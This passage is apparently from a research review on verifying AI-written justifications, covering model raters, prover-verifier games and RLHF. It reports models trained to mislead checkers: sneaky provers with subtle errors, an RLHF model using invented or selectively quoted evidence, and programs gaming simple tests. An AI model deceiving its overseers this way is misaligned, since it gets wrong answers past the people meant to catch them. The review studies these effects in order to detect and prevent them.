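Equal weighting also gives each judgment in a small cell more influence on the score. One changed judgment among the 20 wrong answers that the rater first accepted moves the score by 1.25 points, seven times as much as one among the 140 easy right answers.

### A check against 19 students

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could replace human raters by having both judge 40 answers to competition maths problems. The human raters were 19 university students who had passed a screening test on similar problems. Each student was assigned eight answers with justifications and eight without, each to a different problem. They had three to four minutes per problem and couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator. Three small commercial models judged the same answers, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

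| | Students' accuracy | Models' accuracy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, models judge immediately | 83.6% | 55.0% | 0.065 |
| Answer only, models reason first | 83.6% | 85.0% | 0.481 |
| With justification, models judge immediately | 80.9% | 84.8% | 0.501 |
| With justification, models reason first | 80.9% | 90.8% | 0.488 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Half of these answers were right, so a kappa of 0.50 means that a student and a model agreed about 75% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement and use it to justify model raters in the rest of the paper.

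That seems too generous. If the students and models had been right just as often but made unrelated mistakes, kappa would have been roughly 0.43 with justifications and 0.47 without. The observed values are barely higher. Most of the agreement comes from both groups usually being right, and there is little sign that the same justifications misled both. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how well the students agreed with each other. On a different task, scoring the accuracy of answers, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between people.

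The students were slightly less accurate with justifications (80.9%) than without them (83.6%). With about 290 judgments in all, the difference is around four judgments, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 6. The study can't show that justifications hurt, but it suggests that these students didn't get the large benefit that the models seemed to get.

### When model raters stop standing in for people

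When the models judged immediately, seeing the justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. That gain overstates how useful the justifications were, partly because Zhu and colleagues picked problems so that the models' immediate verdicts on the bare answers would be wrong about half the time. A difference in skill can also inflate the gain, since a worked solution helps a rater who can't solve the problem much more than a student who can. For their main experiments, the researchers therefore let the models reason before judging bare answers, which brought their accuracy close to the students'.

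That match holds for screened students and competition maths. A model that matches those students may be far better than a crowd worker or far worse than a radiologist, and the gap may vary by topic. Models can also be too capable to imitate a reader. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) used models to estimate what people learn from science news and found that, without special instructions, the models answered too accurately and never answered "I don't know". Offering that option brought their answers closer to people's. Even then, the paper recommends using simulated readers to compare texts, not to replace human tests.

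Reliance is harder still to simulate. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same choice to open models with up to 72 billion parameters. People's reliance ranged from 6% to 90% across 15 combinations of subject area and certainty. The closest model missed these rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no difference.

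One of the models still ranked the 15 combinations in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.87), although its rates were off by 30.9 points. Model raters may be more useful for deciding which conditions to test first than for estimating the size of an effect. Wang and Hu don't think their results establish even that, because most of the ranking reflects the obvious fact that people rely more on confident answers. The models were also old, and newer ones may do better.

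*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the presence of fluent reasoning was enough to sway weak model judges, and that well-written but misleading reasoning still fooled strong ones. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the model o4-mini tended to catch altered steps that contained concrete mathematical expressions, which it could check, but to accept those phrased as procedure, with words such as "let" or "substitute". Fluent reasoning also fools people, but not necessarily in the same cases.

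*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that model judges gave high ratings to generated explanations of a learning strategy, but people who read them did no better than people who taught themselves. The paper attributes this mismatch to the rating criteria, which didn't penalize long and complicated text. In exploratory subgroup results, short explanations by experts did help the learners who had started out stronger.

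Readers also need to check what a paper means by "verifiability". Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, use the word for how often a second model reaches the same answer as the first when given its reasoning. If the first model's reasoning about Tony's trips ends in 84, a second model that also answers 84 counts as a success. School maths reasoning scored about 97% on this measure. When the first model had deliberately put an error into its reasoning, second models abandoned 49% of the answers they had got right on their own. The instructions told them to use the reasoning provided, so this tests how well reasoning transfers a conclusion, which is nearly the opposite of testing how well it supports checking.

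### What raised the score and what didn't

Zhu and colleagues used their score to ask whether better models write more verifiable justifications. They followed two small open models through the stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates good answers, and in preference optimization it learns to favour the better of two responses. For one of them, Tulu 3.1, the results on school maths were:

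| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers, missed at first | Wrong answers, caught at first | Right answers, rejected at first | Right answers, accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 32.4% | 73.7% | 70.3% | 89.7% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 85.4% | 71.7% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 95.5% |
| Preference optimization | 82.2% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
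| Final release | 88.2% | 83.9% | 65.6% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 97.4% |

(The last four columns show how often raters judged correctly with the justification in view.)

According to the paper's summary, training raised accuracy but left verifiability flat or worse. Its tables, however, show that the final release scored 5 to 13 points higher on verifiability than the raw model in all eight combinations of model and question set. Most of that gain came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training. Afterwards, the verifiability score moved by less than 5 points in either direction, while accuracy often kept rising.

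Preference optimization had a more worrying effect. In all eight combinations, it made raters more likely to accept answers they had first rejected, whether those answers were right or wrong. We would expect this if preference optimization made every justification more convincing, regardless of the answer.

A comparison of seven models of different sizes gave a starker result. On school maths, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 77.9% of the time and scored 80.4% for verifiability, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 56.9%. When given DeepSeek-V3's justifications, raters rejected only 7% of the wrong answers they had first missed and 26% of those they had first caught. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90.3% of the competition problems and had the highest verifiability score on them, 83.3%.

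Two things weaken this comparison. First, strong models make few mistakes, so their scores depend on very little data. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5% of the competition problems, so half of the cells depend on the equivalent of three wrong answers in 200. Second, the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, on which any rater would struggle. The small rater models may have missed those mistakes because the questions were hard, not because of how the justifications were written. A fairer test would compare justifications for questions that both models get wrong.

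The researchers then rewrote the justifications of three small models but kept their answers. The table gives the range of score changes, in percentage points, across the three models and two question sets in each subject.

| Rewriting method | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −4.7 to +3.0 | −1.4 to +3.7 |
| Formal style | −4.0 to +2.8 | −1.1 to +2.9 |
| Shorter and simpler | −8.0 to +2.0 | −1.1 to +4.3 |
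| Comparison with alternative solutions | +2.4 to +8.3 | −6.9 to +3.6 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | +2.6 to +8.6 |

Restyling didn't reliably help, and on school maths all three styles lowered the score for every model. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. Hedging every answer or none often worked best, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

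In the fourth method, a model compares the solution with several alternatives and rewrites it to point out where they disagree. If most other solutions to Tony's problem divided by 3, the rewrite of the solution that reached 84 could mark its division by 2 as doubtful. If they all divided by 2, there would be nothing to mark. The method helped in all six mathematics comparisons, mostly because raters caught more wrong answers. It was unreliable on factual questions, where several samples from one model can repeat the same false claim.

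In outside fact-checking, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim in the justification, and the rewritten text has a visible note beside any claim the checker calls false or can't verify. This method raised the score in all six comparisons. But a rater who reads "this claim is incorrect" may just be following the checker, so the method will mislead whenever the checker is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested both successful methods only with model raters.

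### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, rather than rewriting its solutions afterwards. They had noticed that training only for correct answers on school maths made the solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

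The method, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues, is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. It needs problems with known answers and runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give higher scores to right solutions than to wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
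3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins with fresh copies of both models.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every helpful solution (completeness) and rejects every wrong one, however cleverly written (soundness). In practice, the researchers settled for getting closer to both. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds.

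Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at checking helpful solutions. They also became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, whose mistakes grew subtler. A late sneaky solution might get all the arithmetic right but mistranslate one phrase of the problem. Kirchner and colleagues take this as evidence that solutions that are easy or hard for a small verifier to check are also easy or hard for people to check.

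It may be, but we can't tell from average accuracy. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones are wrong, so unless the researchers balanced the samples, contractors would show the same two trends if they had only become more willing to accept solutions. The sneaky results also come from a pilot that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. A cleaner test would be to measure how often contractors accepted right and wrong solutions by the same helpful prover.

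Training for checkability also lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. To address this, Kirchner and colleagues had suggested having one model solve the problem and a second make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness, then train a translator to rewrite its solution to convince the verifier without changing the answer.

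With small, old models, the solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%, while a single prover trained in the original way got 22.3%. The loss of accuracy had disappeared, but this was almost guaranteed because training penalized the translator for changing an answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the original method's low score may be partly due to the prover having no room to reason before writing its proof.

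We don't know whether the translations are easier to check, because they weren't tested on people. Kim and Lee observed only that they became shorter and more structured, and Zhu and colleagues found that such changes don't reliably help even model raters. The training reward is another reason for doubt. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to defend its wrong answers as well as its right ones. In training, a translation that convinced the verifier less than the translator's other attempts got the heaviest penalty, even when the solver's answer was wrong. Unless the verifier is good at rejecting errors, this rewards translations simply for being persuasive.

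### What training on approval does

Most AI assistants are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that this model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to spot.

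They used two small models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the change.

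| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people's judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. People hadn't become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

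Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, but they used invented or selectively quoted evidence that looked relevant. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. The reward in the programming experiment was a proxy for approval, chosen because the students tended to write only a few simple tests.

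When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less. But correctness alone isn't a sufficient target, since training for it produced Kirchner and colleagues' unreadable solutions. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and later training methods may behave differently. Still, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which feedback training increased both satisfaction ratings and vague, empty and misleading language.

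### Why a training target needs fresh human tests

The reviewer's decision might be a better target. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on records of human decisions to predict what a person will do after reading an explanation. It then optimizes the explanations to raise the predicted chance of a correct decision. A developer could use the balanced score in a similar way.

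The prediction is still a stand-in for human judgment, and training can exploit the differences between the two. Suppose a model learns to write "therefore" in solutions it rates as likely to be right and "thus" in the rest. A rater that picks up the pattern could get a very high balanced score, while a person reading the same solutions would notice nothing. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar with one version of their reward. The helpful and sneaky roles seemed to drift into different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the error. In another version, they trained the prover only to convince the verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, although that accuracy result also comes from the flawed pilot.

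An earlier check of the rater doesn't remove this risk. The 19 students judged ordinary justifications, and their agreement with the models may not hold for justifications that a later model has learned to write for those raters. Using different raters for the final test, as *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) does for explanations of product recommendations, catches tricks that work on only one rater but misses those that exploit weaknesses all the raters share and people don't.

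So a developer who trains on any such score should test the trained model's explanations on people who had no part in producing the training data. These people should judge right and wrong answers to new questions, including questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. If they accept more of the wrong answers after training, the developer should check d′ before treating a higher score as an improvement. The developer should also repeat the test after each substantial round of training, because the model's explanations will have changed.
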